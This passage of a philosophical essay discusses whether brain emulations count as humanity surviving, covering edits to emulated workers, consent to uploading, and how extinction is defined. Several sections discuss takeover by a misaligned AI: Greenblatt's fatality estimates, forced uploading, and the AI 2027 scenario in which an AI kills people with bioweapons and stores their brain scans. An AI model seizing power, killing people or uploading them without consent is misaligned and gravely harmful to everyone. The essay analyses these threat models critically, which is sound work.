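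Hanson thinks contracts would secure most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an em could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it ends when the copy can no longer pay for it. But Ruth may agree at nine o'clock and feel differently at ten. Hanson allows that there would be some selection for ems who accept such endings peacefully, so he and Shulman differ mainly over how much selection would be needed.

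### A man who works for a few hundred hours

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, describes the employer's problem well. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first human brain image that could run on a computer, copied from Miguel Acevedo. Most later uploads wake in terror, but Acevedo's wakes cheerful and willing, so people around the world run copies of him to do dull work. Each copy works well for a few hundred subjective hours, then gets worse and eventually revolts, and the operators start another. The living Acevedo comes to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life.

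Hardly anyone has altered Acevedo's mind. He is still recognisably human, which is why the story is so unpleasant and why he stops working. An employer who could remove whatever makes him revolt would have a better tool, and readers might find the result less disturbing. *Masterpiece* (Ngo, 2024), a fictional sequel, is about a contest in which every entry is a modified version of the same man.

qntm has since written that the story isn't about uploading. A reader who linked to that essay in MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) complained that the site's earlier discussion had barely touched on what "Lena" implied about the present. An employer doesn't need a brain scanner to treat people as interchangeable, but a scanner would remove one of the limits on doing so, which is that people quit.

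### Tweaks

Hanson calls small changes to an em's mind "tweaks". Engineers could find them without understanding the brain, just as someone who can't write a web page can often work out how to change its background colour. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that ems may try to suppress their sexuality, because sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. The effect would resemble castration, but an em might be able to switch it on and off.

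Alexander replies on Slate Star Codex that a psychiatrist can already do this with a high enough dose of an antidepressant, and that he would expect it about ten minutes into the em era. Two other tweaks worry him more. One is a stimulant that acts only on the parts of the brain that control attention, with no body for it to harm. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy, and says the em's boss would increase the dose. The other is direct control of the brain's reward centres. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, because free workers would cost no more than slaves and work better, but Alexander thinks having somebody else control your reward centre would be worse than slavery.

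In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human habits are more useful than they look. Breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, and a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who get on well with people, and love and sex help with that. Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time. Hanson says an em economy would have demand for many copies of such a person, pretty much as he is.

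This argument is reasonable for people with careers but weaker for spurs, who do most of the work in Hanson's own scenario, since someone who will exist for an hour has no colleagues to win over. Hanson also says he isn't offering long-term assurances. A commenter on his post pointed out that even a small improvement could matter, because if an altered em did the same work on 10 per cent less hardware, a company would have no reason not to use it, and its copies could take over an industry.

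### Work without play, and work without anyone

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could remove most of what people value, even if nobody intended it. People enjoy jokes, games, dancing, friendship and raising children because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but those tendencies may not always help. In the future Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful minds do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

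Evolution works slowly on humans because a generation takes decades and most couples have fewer children than they could. Uploads could double their numbers in days. They could also look ahead, as Bostrom noted in 2002, and modify themselves at once instead of waiting for rivals to outcompete them. Ruth might give up the choir without her employer ordering her to, because she could see that other accountants who kept their hobbies were running out of money.

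Some apparently useless traits and behaviours survive in nature because only a fit animal can sustain them. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit or music may partly work in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play among uploads. Many displays serve to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its wit or music.

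Bostrom's other scenario concerns consciousness. Once engineers can separate the parts of an uploaded mind, Ruth might rent a module that does arithmetic better than she does, then one for language, and later one that makes her decisions. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves would lose ground to those that didn't. The result might be a rich and complicated society in which nothing has any experiences. Bostrom thinks such a world would be worthless, because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth.

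Bostrom allows that the modules might need to fit one another so closely that whole, roughly human minds remained the most efficient arrangement. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident of this. The playful minds might die out, or they might live on as a shrinking share of a growing population. Bostrom counts both as disasters, because the other minds would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But the difference matters a great deal for whether humanity survives, since in the second case a few million unedited people might still be living on a well-protected estate.

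### Six edits to one accountant

Ruth's employer now makes six cumulative changes to her. The table shows how the results fare on four tests: whether the woman who was scanned would endorse the change, whether her memory and character continue, whether the emulation still has typical human motives, and whether it can still recognise moral reasons and act on them.

| Edit | Original's endorsement | Memory and character | Typical human motives | Moral agency |
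|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiredness | Probably | Almost unchanged | Loses the wish for rest | Intact |
| Love of the work | In a small dose | Priorities shift | Present, in a different order | At risk if the employer controls the reward |
| No wish for family | No, except as a temporary switch | Memories stay, attachments go | Loses love and the wish for children | Weaker |
| No fear of deletion | Depends on her view of identity | Little further change | Loses self-preservation | Harder to threaten, easier to waste |
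| No memory between tasks | For an hour, hardly for good | Stops at the saved state | Loses plans and hopes | Cannot keep promises or notice patterns |
| No inner life | No | Records that nobody remembers | None | Probably none |

The first edit, to remove fatigue, would be popular, and it would make a person no less human than coffee does. Hanson cites research suggesting that fatigue reduces mental performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it ten times as fast, so people need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks. An accountant who never tired could then do about 11 per cent more work, which is enough to drive the others out. The firm might not need to alter her, since it could let her have one good night's sleep and start every copy from the next morning.

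Love of the work is harder to judge. Ruth chose accountancy and might be glad to enjoy it more, though not more than she enjoys her son. People who love their jobs are human and, as Hanson says, among the people we admire most. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against imagining how we would feel in the worker's place, because what matters is how the worker feels. The problem arises when Ruth is asked to sign false accounts. She once resigned rather than do so, which cost her a salary. If her employer controls what feels good to her and has tied it to finishing the job, refusing would also take away nearly all her pleasure. She could still see that signing was wrong, but fewer people would refuse under those conditions.

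Without the wish for family, she remembers teaching her son to swim and has no particular desire to see him. A check against photographs and diaries would find her memories as accurate as before, but her husband would notice the change within a minute. The original Ruth would almost certainly refuse this edit, though she might accept one that she could turn off after work, much as people working away from home try not to think about home. The edit also removes the wish for children, which might one day lead Hanson's clans to pay to raise them. It probably makes her a worse judge of right and wrong too, because she knows that false accounts ruin pensioners but no longer loves anyone they could ruin.

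Removing the fear of deletion looks like the most inhuman change so far, but some philosophers have spent their lives trying to lose their fear of death. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because once it has happened we no longer exist. If Ruth already agreed with Parfit, she might welcome the edit. It also helps her follow her conscience, because nobody can now bully her into signing anything by threatening to delete her. But she may stop seeing why deletion is bad for other people, and an army of minds edited this way would not be much deterred by Shulman's 90 per cent casualties.

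Losing all memory between tasks requires no change to Ruth's mind. The firm just restarts her from the same morning every time. In one way she stays closer to the original than any living person could, because in a thousand years she will still be fifty-one and remember everything about that week. But she never changes as a person, and she can't look forward to anything. The restarts also limit her moral agency in a less obvious way. Suppose the firm splits a fraud into four hundred pieces that each look harmless, and gives each copy only one. Every copy still has the principles that once made her resign, but the firm has ensured that none of them sees a reason to act on those principles.

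For the last edit, the firm replaces parts of Ruth one by one with standard modules, as Bostrom describes, until the system does her job with no conscious experience of doing it. Chalmers's argument that consciousness persists through gradual replacement doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each new part does exactly what the old one did. These modules do different things, and only the finished ledgers are the same. Functionalists can therefore accept that Ruth is gone. The system may still decline to sign false accounts because somebody programmed it to, but it would be odd to praise it for honesty.

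Each of the first five edits, taken alone, gives Ruth a trait that some actual people have. A few people need very little sleep. Others live for their work, want neither partner nor children, or face death calmly. The American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories after an operation in 1953, and nobody who met him doubted that he was human. But no actual person has all five traits, let alone a whole society. So it is hard to name the edit at which Ruth stops being human. It is much easier to say that ten billion emulations with all five traits would have lost most of what people want to preserve when they hope humanity survives. Under Hanson's broad definition, they would still be our descendants.

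### Coffee, chillies and who chooses

People already change themselves with drugs, training and culture, as when soldiers learn to run towards gunfire or monks learn to live without families. Hanson has argued that humans can already hold a wide range of values, and that emulations would inherit this flexibility and might add to it by altering their brains directly. *How Plastic Are Values?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. About a quarter of the world's adults regularly eat chilli peppers, which set off a pain channel in mammals, having learned to experience the burning as pleasant or exciting. In one experiment, people who had watched someone else report little pain from electric shocks had steadier heart rates when they were shocked themselves. Hanson concludes that we should worry less about whether future people will be happy, because within wide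 limits they can learn to like whatever their world requires.

The chillies example better shows what is missing from Ruth's case. Henrich says that nobody forces children to like chillies. They want to because people they admire do, and they change gradually and could give up along the way. Ruth's employer picks the change without giving her a say, makes it overnight and keeps it if output rises. Once the edit is in place, she no longer has the wishes that might have led her to object.

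Defenders of Hanson can reply that nobody chooses their culture either. Parents, priests and advertisers shaped the original Ruth before she was old enough to have a view, some of them for profit. That is true, but they were shaping a mind that could resist. Children often hate the chillies, leave the church or quarrel with their fathers. Hanson himself says that preferences aren't completely plastic. Human drives limit how far any culture can change people, but editing changes the drives themselves.

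In *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks readers who dislike the em world to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents and to notice what they enjoy and take pride in. This is good advice when the residents are farmers or foragers, but it doesn't work for people whose employer has set how proud they feel, because they would approve of their lives whether or not those lives were good.

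Hanson also observes, in *How Culturally Plastic?* on Overcoming Bias, that whenever an old era's values have got in the way of a new era, the new era has won. Bostrom argues that winning in this way isn't necessarily good. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be a good thing.

### Safeguards

Bostrom thinks a ban on creating minds that only work can't succeed on its own, because some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead, and there is no decent way to remove them. Preventing every new variety of mind from appearing would mean banning experiments and freezing society.

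He prefers to change which minds do well. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep their enjoyments and experiences. Firms would still use empty modules where they brought the greatest benefit, and people like the original Ruth could afford to exist. He doesn't trust the market to arrange this. Even if everybody wanted such people to exist in a thousand years, each would leave the expense to others, and the more efficient minds might meanwhile steal from the rest or change the laws in their favour.

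The policy would have to apply everywhere, since a country that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could carry it out. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build. A state could staff its police with copies of one reliable person, restart them before their views drifted, and assign one to every resident. Rival states could inspect each other with joint teams of such copies. The same police could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, which makes the choice of person extremely important. Shulman mainly recommends selecting, testing and bringing up the earliest emulations with great care,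 so that the groups that grow out of them start from decent values.

Other proposals protect the individual. Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), suggests that researchers assume an emulation may have any mental property that the original had, and treat it accordingly. Researchers who did so could hardly run Shulman's experiments, in which most of the altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill. Bostrom and Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They add that consent isn't enough if somebody engineered it, or if one unusually compliant individual could be copied into an enormous underclass. Both objections could be raised against Hanson's contracts.

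Emulation allows a protection that parents and generals cannot offer. The firm has the unedited Ruth on file, so it could start her up before altering her, show her the accountant it plans to make of her and ask whether she agrees. It could ask again every year. An independent body would have to hold the file and ask the questions, because a firm that controlled everything Ruth saw and heard could lie to her, as Acevedo's operators do in "Lena".

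## Uploading by consent and uploading by force

Asking Ruth before editing her is of limited use if nobody asked before scanning her. The ten billion emulations of 2150 could have come about in two ways. In the first history, everyone who became an emulation went to a clinic and signed a form. In the second, an AI that had seized power sent robots to collect people, scanned them with or without their consent, then lost interest in Earth and left the emulations to run their own affairs. Neither world contains any biological humans, and because the scans were equally good, both contain the same emulations, except for their memories of their last day in a body.

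The second history is plainly much worse, but it is less clear whether the difference affects humanity's survival or only who did wrong.

### Which uploads count as deaths

To forecast deaths from an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt had to decide whether uploaded people count as survivors. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) considers what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, took effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and that the chance of literal human extinction would be around 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he defines his terms carefully, and consent plays a large role in the definitions.

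| What the AI does | A death, on Greenblatt's definition? |
|---|---|
| Uploads someone who has agreed to it | No |
| Uploads someone without asking, who would be fine with it on reflection | No |
| Uploads someone without asking, who would not be fine with it on reflection | Yes |
| Uploads someone without asking, who objects only to what happens to them afterwards | Yes |
| Rewires someone's brain without informed consent so that they highly approve of the AI | Yes |

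Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of literally every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He would not call it extinction if people made an informed decision to stop existing when they could have gone on, or to change themselves into very inhuman beings.

The first history therefore contains no deaths from uploading and no extinction. The second almost certainly isn't an extinction either, because extinction requires everyone to be dead, and among eight billion people some would surely come to accept having been uploaded and so count as survivors. If half of them would, the AI has killed four billion people, but humanity has survived. On these definitions, consent can change the death toll by billions but rarely determines whether humanity is extinct.

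Greenblatt was trying to measure the harm that misaligned AIs might do, so it would be unfair to read his definitions as a theory of what humanity is. He also excludes from "takeover" any outcome in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of the power. But the definitions affect his results. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised his estimate of extinction through the AIs' industrial expansion from 15 per cent to perhaps 25, and said that the details of what counts as extinction accounted for much of the change.

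### The price of leaving people their bodies

Forced uploading is most likely from an AI that cares slightly about people. An AI that didn't care about them at all would have no reason to upload them, and one that cared a lot would ask first.

Greenblatt expects that AIs with full control would expand their industry until it killed everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless they had some motive to prevent this. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while the AIs wrecked the planet would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less. An AI prepared to devote a hundred-billionth of its resources to humanity might therefore scan everyone and take the planet.

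One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought these sums meant that nobody would be left with a body. If a person needs about eight tonnes of matter, a hundred times their own weight, to live in minimal comfort, then by the reader's estimate a computer built from that much matter could do as many calculations in one second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. An AI that wanted calculations would consider that a lot to give up for one second of someone's life.

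Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who met aliens on a planet of their own would do something as bad as killing them to use their matter. He also argued that most of the AI's loss comes at the start, when it has to pause to round people up. It has to do that whether it shelters them or scans them, and he thinks the delays are comparable. If he is right, an AI that knew people regarded uploading as death would gain very little by uploading them anyway.

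### Scans that nobody runs

An AI could also make the scans and never start the emulations. This is roughly what happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

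Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." But by 2035 the scans are in a memory bank along with the genomes of plants and animals, and the story ends with a glorious future for Earth-born civilisation, "but not with us". They offer the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and don't reconcile the footnote with the ending.

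The footnote can be right only if somebody eventually runs the scans. Even then, nobody would have survived on Olson's or Weber's view, because the victims' brains are gone. On views more favourable to uploading, survival requires a later person with the victim's memories and character, and a file doesn't remember anything. A patient under general anaesthetic is alive despite having no experiences, but the patient's brain is still working and will normally wake by itself. The scan will do nothing unless Consensus-1, which has just killed everybody, chooses to run it.

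Greenblatt agrees with a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that people whom an AI uploads, pauses and never restarts count as dead. The commenter imagines an AI keeping paused uploads in case it meets another AI that values biological minds and would trade for them. Greenblatt expects that any AI with a motive to make uploads would run some, since running them takes so few resources.

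Even a small chance of revival would matter to people who think uploading is survival. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected number of survivors among the eight billion scans would be 80 million. But a single decision would probably cover all the scans, so by far the most likely outcome would be that nobody woke.

Running a scan briefly is not much better than never running it. An AI studying people might start a scan, question it for an hour and delete it. Most people would object to such an afterlife, and on Greenblatt's definition that objection is enough to make the upload a death.

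For the lineage, the memory bank is a little like a seed bank that holds the last seeds of a plant species. Botanists don't give up on a species while its seeds could still germinate, but they would if the only person with access to the seeds didn't want to grow them.

### Consenting while the experts disagree

In the first history, people consent to uploading although philosophers disagree about whether it is death. The disagreement alone doesn't invalidate their consent. Patients consent to treatments that doctors disagree about, and a doctor who explains the disagreement has done what consent requires. But an uploading clinic couldn't count how many patients survived, as surgeons can, because every emulation would report having survived.

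Each side also thinks the other's mistake is fatal. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay on the Brain Preservation Foundation's website, imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents rejected brain preservation and uploading, and concluding that ignorance and superstition killed them. Olson could say that the people who signed were also killed by their mistake.

A clinic could solve part of the problem by adding a second question to the consent form: would you still want this if it meant you would die and somebody exactly like you would live on? Someone who answers yes has agreed to the outcome, whichever side is right about whether people survive uploading. A person who answers no can still choose to take the risk, as a mountaineer does, but nobody knows the odds.

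Two small surveys suggest that people are far from unanimous about uploading. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), 128 people spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from a television drama and a video game. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body were dying, and a sizeable share were unsure. Twenty-eight per cent would accept surviving as a copy. Most thought life as an upload would be worth living, but most were also troubled by the idea of no longer being strictly human. The clips may have swayed their answers. In an earlier survey of 82 people, just over a quarter would have uploaded and almost twice as many would not.

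Greenblatt's phrase "on reflection" also leaves open who does the reflecting. After a destructive scan only the emulation can, and if Hanson is right about people who step out of a transporter, it will almost certainly be content. If its contentment counted, an AI could scan everyone by force and the emulations would forgive it. On Olson's view, the people forgiving it would not be the people it had killed. So the judgement that matters has to be the original person's, and the AI would have to predict it.

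A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* finds it reasonable for an AI to claim that it knows better than you what you would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt admits such cases are messy. He thinks a natural rule for an AI with some kindness would be not to upload people who consider uploading death unless there were no better option. He says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his fatality estimates.

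The commenter's claim might be true of many people. But patients who firmly object to blood transfusions are allowed to refuse them, even if they may be mistaken, and a doctor who expects a patient to change their mind in a month is supposed to wait.

### Money and family

In another case from the comments, an AI manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living on at some modest standard, and uploading to a life a thousand times better. The commenter expects most people to upload and calls their consent ambiguous at best.

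People could be forced to upload without anyone planning it. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of *The Age of Em*, argues, much as Caplan did, that uploads would find a way to take the income of biological humans, who would then go extinct unless the uploads gave them some sort of welfare. Someone with no savings could have to choose between uploading and going hungry.

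Pressure doesn't always invalidate consent. A cancer patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die still consents, whereas someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint doesn't, because the robber has made the alternative terrible. Economic pressure to upload lies somewhere between these cases. One useful test is whether people would have chosen uploading if life in a body had stayed as comfortable as it was before uploads took the jobs. If they wouldn't have, the clinic may be blameless because they signed, but a government that could have kept them fed and didn't is still to blame.

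Families would exert pressure too. When Thornton and colleagues asked people to rank the attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones after death came first with 165 points, and greater happiness came second with 98. People who would upload to stay with their families would probably also upload to follow them. Even if nobody threatens her, a widow whose children and friends have all uploaded may agree to upload mostly because she would otherwise be alone.

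### People who refuse, and children

Some people would regard uploading as worse than dying. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that many religious people would rather die an ordinary death, hoping their souls will continue, than live as uploads that an AI might trade to aliens for their zoo. In the study by Thornton and colleagues, around a quarter of participants, including one who saw "a charm in becoming compost", wanted neither immortality nor a fixed extension of life.

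At the least, nobody should scan people who refuse uploading, and the ban should cover their bodies after death, which is when Consensus-1 did its scanning. They would also need land, food and doctors, which an economy of emulations could easily afford. It couldn't supply other biological people for company, since nobody has a duty to stay biological so that a neighbour has someone to marry. Refusers could therefore lose a good deal without anyone having wronged them.

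Children can't consent. Parents decide about their treatment, but if a procedure is irreversible and experts dispute it, doctors usually wait until the child is old enough to choose, unless it is urgent. A dying child might be an exception. If the first history followed this rule, its children grew up in bodies while some of their parents were already emulations, then chose at eighteen, when refusing meant being left behind. If it didn't, some people in it were uploaded without choosing to be.

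Nobody can ask the people who would have been born in later centuries, because they never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether they have any claim to be born. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and she concludes that only the last two reasons count. If emulations learned to raise new minds from infancy, those minds would not have agreed to live without a body, though babies don't agree to live with one either.

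### Two per cent a year

How fast would the first history go? Suppose that uploading becomes available when eight billion biological humans are alive, and that 2 per cent of those who remain choose it each year. If births and ordinary deaths balanced, the number left after t years would be:

8 billion × 0.98^t

Half would be left after about 34 years. But births are unlikely to keep up. At about 1.4 children per woman, each generation is roughly two-thirds the size of the one before. At 0.7, about South Korea's rate in 2023, it is one-third. If a generation takes thirty years, the formula has to be multiplied by (2/3)^(t/30) for the first rate or (1/3)^(t/30) for the second.

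| Size of each generation | Left after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2.9 billion | 1.1 billion | 140 million |
| Two-thirds of the last | 1.5 billion | 275 million | 9 million |
| One-third of the last | 470 million | 27 million | 93,000 |

None of these reaches zero by 2150. If uploading began in 2070 and each generation were two-thirds the size of the last, about 24 per cent of the remaining humans would have to upload every year for none to be left by then.

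The sums assume that the people who upload are a cross-section of the population. If they were mostly people about to die, the biological population would fall more slowly, because they would soon have died anyway. But 2 per cent of eight billion is 160 million people, and only a little over 60 million die each year at present, so at first most of the volunteers would have years left to live.

The steady 2 per cent is the least realistic assumption. The keenest people would upload first, and those left would be increasingly hard to persuade. If a quarter of humanity never uploaded and had enough children to replace themselves, the biological population would level off at two billion. Some groups of refusers might even grow. The Amish of North America, who reject much modern technology, double their numbers about every twenty years, so they could lose 2 per cent a year to uploading and still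 increase.

Free choice alone probably wouldn't leave the world without any biological humans by 2150. Anyone told that everybody in such a world had chosen to upload would have reason to ask what happened to those who refused.

No one in this calculation chooses the end of biological humanity. Each person agrees only to their own upload, at a time when millions or billions of others still have bodies. Greenblatt's exception covers cases in which humans decide to cease existing, and it isn't obvious that billions of private decisions over two centuries amount to that. A society that wanted to decide collectively could hold a vote when the biological population fell to, say, a hundred million.

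### Changing one's mind

Someone halfway through gradual replacement can ask the surgeons to stop, whereas a destructive scan cannot be undone. Engineers might one day grow a body for the emulation, but that body would have a new brain, and anyone who thought the scan had killed Dave would not think this had revived him.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that uploading everyone would keep an AI's options open, because it could rebuild the Solar System later and put people back. This is reassuring only to people who already believe they would survive the scan.

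A society can change course for much longer than a person can. Even in the bottom row of the table, 93,000 people are left after two hundred years, more than enough to repopulate the Earth if they wanted to and had somewhere to live. The first history would give people generations to notice if they were making a mistake, while the second might be over in a week. This seems a better reason to insist on consent than any definition of extinction, because people who are free to refuse keep biological humanity in existence while everyone else finds out how uploading goes.

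### Whether a chosen extinction is still an extinction

Greenblatt's exception for people who knowingly choose to cease to exist makes sense for counting an AI's victims, but it sounds odd as a general account of extinction. If everyone freely decided to have no children, eventually no humans would be left, yet humanity would not have gone extinct as he uses the term.

On the alternative view, extinction depends on who is left, and consent affects only whether anyone is to blame. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. All of them were free to leave. When the last one dies, the sect will have died out, though nobody will have wronged it. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) distinguishes going extinct, a process, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Consent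 can make the process harmless, but the group is still extinct afterwards.

Finneron-Burns's two papers together allow this verdict. She holds that emulations would not count as humanity, so on her definition humanity has ended in both histories. But if nobody in the first history suffered pain, an unwanted death or lasting distress, her contractualism gives no reason to call that ending wrong.

This second view is closer to how people usually talk, and it explains why the two histories seem so different morally even though they lead to the same world. If emulations are humanity, then humanity survived in both histories, though in the second it suffered the worst crime ever committed. Otherwise it ended in both. Consent affects whether humanity survived only for someone like Williams, who starts from loyalty to one's own kind. People who queue to become emulations have presumably accepted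 emulations as their own kind, while people whom robots drag to the scanner may have rejected them until they died.

Bostrom made a remark in 2002 that fits neither view neatly. He considered whether humanity might become "illuminated" and commit collective suicide or stop reproducing. He wrote that this would be no existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, but that "erroneous collective suicide" would be one. So what matters to him is whether the choice is correct, which universal agreement doesn't guarantee.

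So in the first history, eight billion people could give valid consent and the result could still be a catastrophe. If only living tissue can have experiences, everyone would have consented without being lied to, and the world would contain no one who felt anything. Scientific American treats the chance that uploads would not be conscious as a reason not to upload. By the same reasoning, if emulations are conscious, the second history could end in a better world than that, even though it began with a crime.

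Bostrom thought humanity was extremely unlikely to commit collective suicide by mistake. He was surely right about ordinary suicide, since most people want to live and know what dying is. Collective suicide by uploading would be a much easier mistake to make, because most people who chose to upload would be trying to go on living.

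## Extinct or not: how risk researchers and forecasters classify emulation futures

People who forecast extinction have to define it so that someone can later judge which forecasts were right. In 2017 a user called jzima posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 1 per cent.

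The question's fine print counts only biological creatures as human. They must either descend from people alive around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births or be able to have viable offspring with such people. It explicitly excludes AIs and "ems". The answer is no if even one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe, provided the people running the site know about it.

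Suppose the ten billion emulations of 2150 inherited the website and extended its question to their own time. If one biological human were still alive, they would have to record that humanity had survived. When that person died, they would have to record its extinction, though little else had changed. A trader in a betting market that borrowed this definition pointed out that if everyone uploaded, the people who had bet on extinction would win, and could collect their winnings if the market was still running.

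The definition is usefully blunt, because a judge can find out whether anyone alive was born to a human mother without deciding whether emulations are conscious or whether Dave survived his scan. It still leaves some odd cases. If surgeons replaced Dave's brain one per cent at a time and then did the same to his body, he would still have a human mother and would never have been copied. At some point he would stop being a biological creature, but the small print doesn't specify when. The second test also lets the species come back. If the emulations assembled a human genome and grew a child from it in an artificial womb, she would count because she could have had children with people from 2000, even though she would have no chain of live births behind her.

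### A footnote that some voters ignored

In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill defined human extinction differently, as the point when nobody is left in the human lineage, in which he includes descendant species, post-humans and "human uploads". He uses "total extinction" for the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not total extinction. By these definitions, neither has happened in the world of the ten billion emulations.

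The Effective Altruism Forum is a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked its readers whether extra effort would do more good by making "our" extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. MacAskill wanted to prevent confusion about "our", which a footnote defined as Earth-originating intelligent life. The footnote explained that most of the future's expected value probably lay in worlds where digital minds were flourishing.

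One voter in the *Discussion Thread* complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question, because AI could take over and wipe out biological humans this century and it wouldn't count as extinction as long as the AI kept going. The voter ignored the footnote and answered the question as most people would understand it. Another voter followed the footnote and classed nearly all work on catastrophic risks from AI as improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. A reader thought the second voter must have used the voting scale backwards.

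An organiser suggested a fix in which worlds with morally valuable digital minds would count as non-extinction. Worlds in which humans had died out and only unconscious AI remained would count as extinction. The emulations of 2150 would then count as survivors if they were conscious. But a voter could not classify the world of 2150 without first deciding between functionalism and Seth's view that only living things are likely to be conscious.

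Another participant objected that the fix built a moral judgement into the question, so people who think there are no objective moral truths might never agree on whether an extinction had happened. It was also unclear how to classify a huge AI system with a little moral value in one of its parts. This participant preferred MacAskill's terms. The organiser kept the original definition and added a note to the announcement that, for the purposes of the week, it would not be extinction if conscious AIs killed all the humans and then lived good lives. The organiser was content to treat this as a feature of the definition.

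It is hard to blame the voters or the organiser for the confusion. A footnote can redefine a word, but people still read it in its usual sense, and a world with no living humans sounds like extinction to most people.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's approach makes it less important who counts as human, because it asks what becomes of the potential of intelligent life. His 2002 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds:

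- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a stage at which technology has taken people far beyond present human limits.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value, or ends up with only a tiny part of what it could have had.

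This scheme and the one on Metaculus can give opposite answers. If a population of ten billion biological humans survived for a hundred thousand years with roughly today's technology, Metaculus would record survival on every closing date, but Bostrom would call it a crunch. Metaculus would record extinction if everyone uploaded and their civilisation thrived, while Bostrom would see no catastrophe.

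Bostrom's main example of a shriek is a single upload that improves itself and takes over the world. To do this, it has to pull far ahead quickly, while everyone else is still at a roughly human level. The future is then limited from the start to what one egoist wants, which in the worst case would be worse than nothing. The outcome isn't a bang, because intelligent life continues, or a crunch, because posthumanity has arrived. It also isn't a whimper, because nothing of value drains away over generations.

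An extinction count would not include this disaster. If the ruler let the biological humans die out and filled the Earth with ten billion copies of itself, the human lineage would have ten billion members on MacAskill's definition, all of them uploads. The effective number of founders, which measured the variety of Hanson's clans, would be one.

A shriek is harder to identify than an extinction because, as Bostrom admits, nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He raises the possibility that a desirable future should include as many as possible of the people alive now. If so, an eighty-year delay before posthumanity would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everything then went well, because nearly everyone alive today would have died before they could take part. He leaves the matter unresolved, but someone who accepted the idea would have a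 reason to hurry the development of uploading.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom explicitly says, as the taxonomy implies, that our biological species as such is not what we have reason to value. Finneron-Burns quotes another passage from the paper, in which Bostrom says that a small human population eking out a miserable existence would be an existential catastrophe.

### Definitions of humanity and theories of the self

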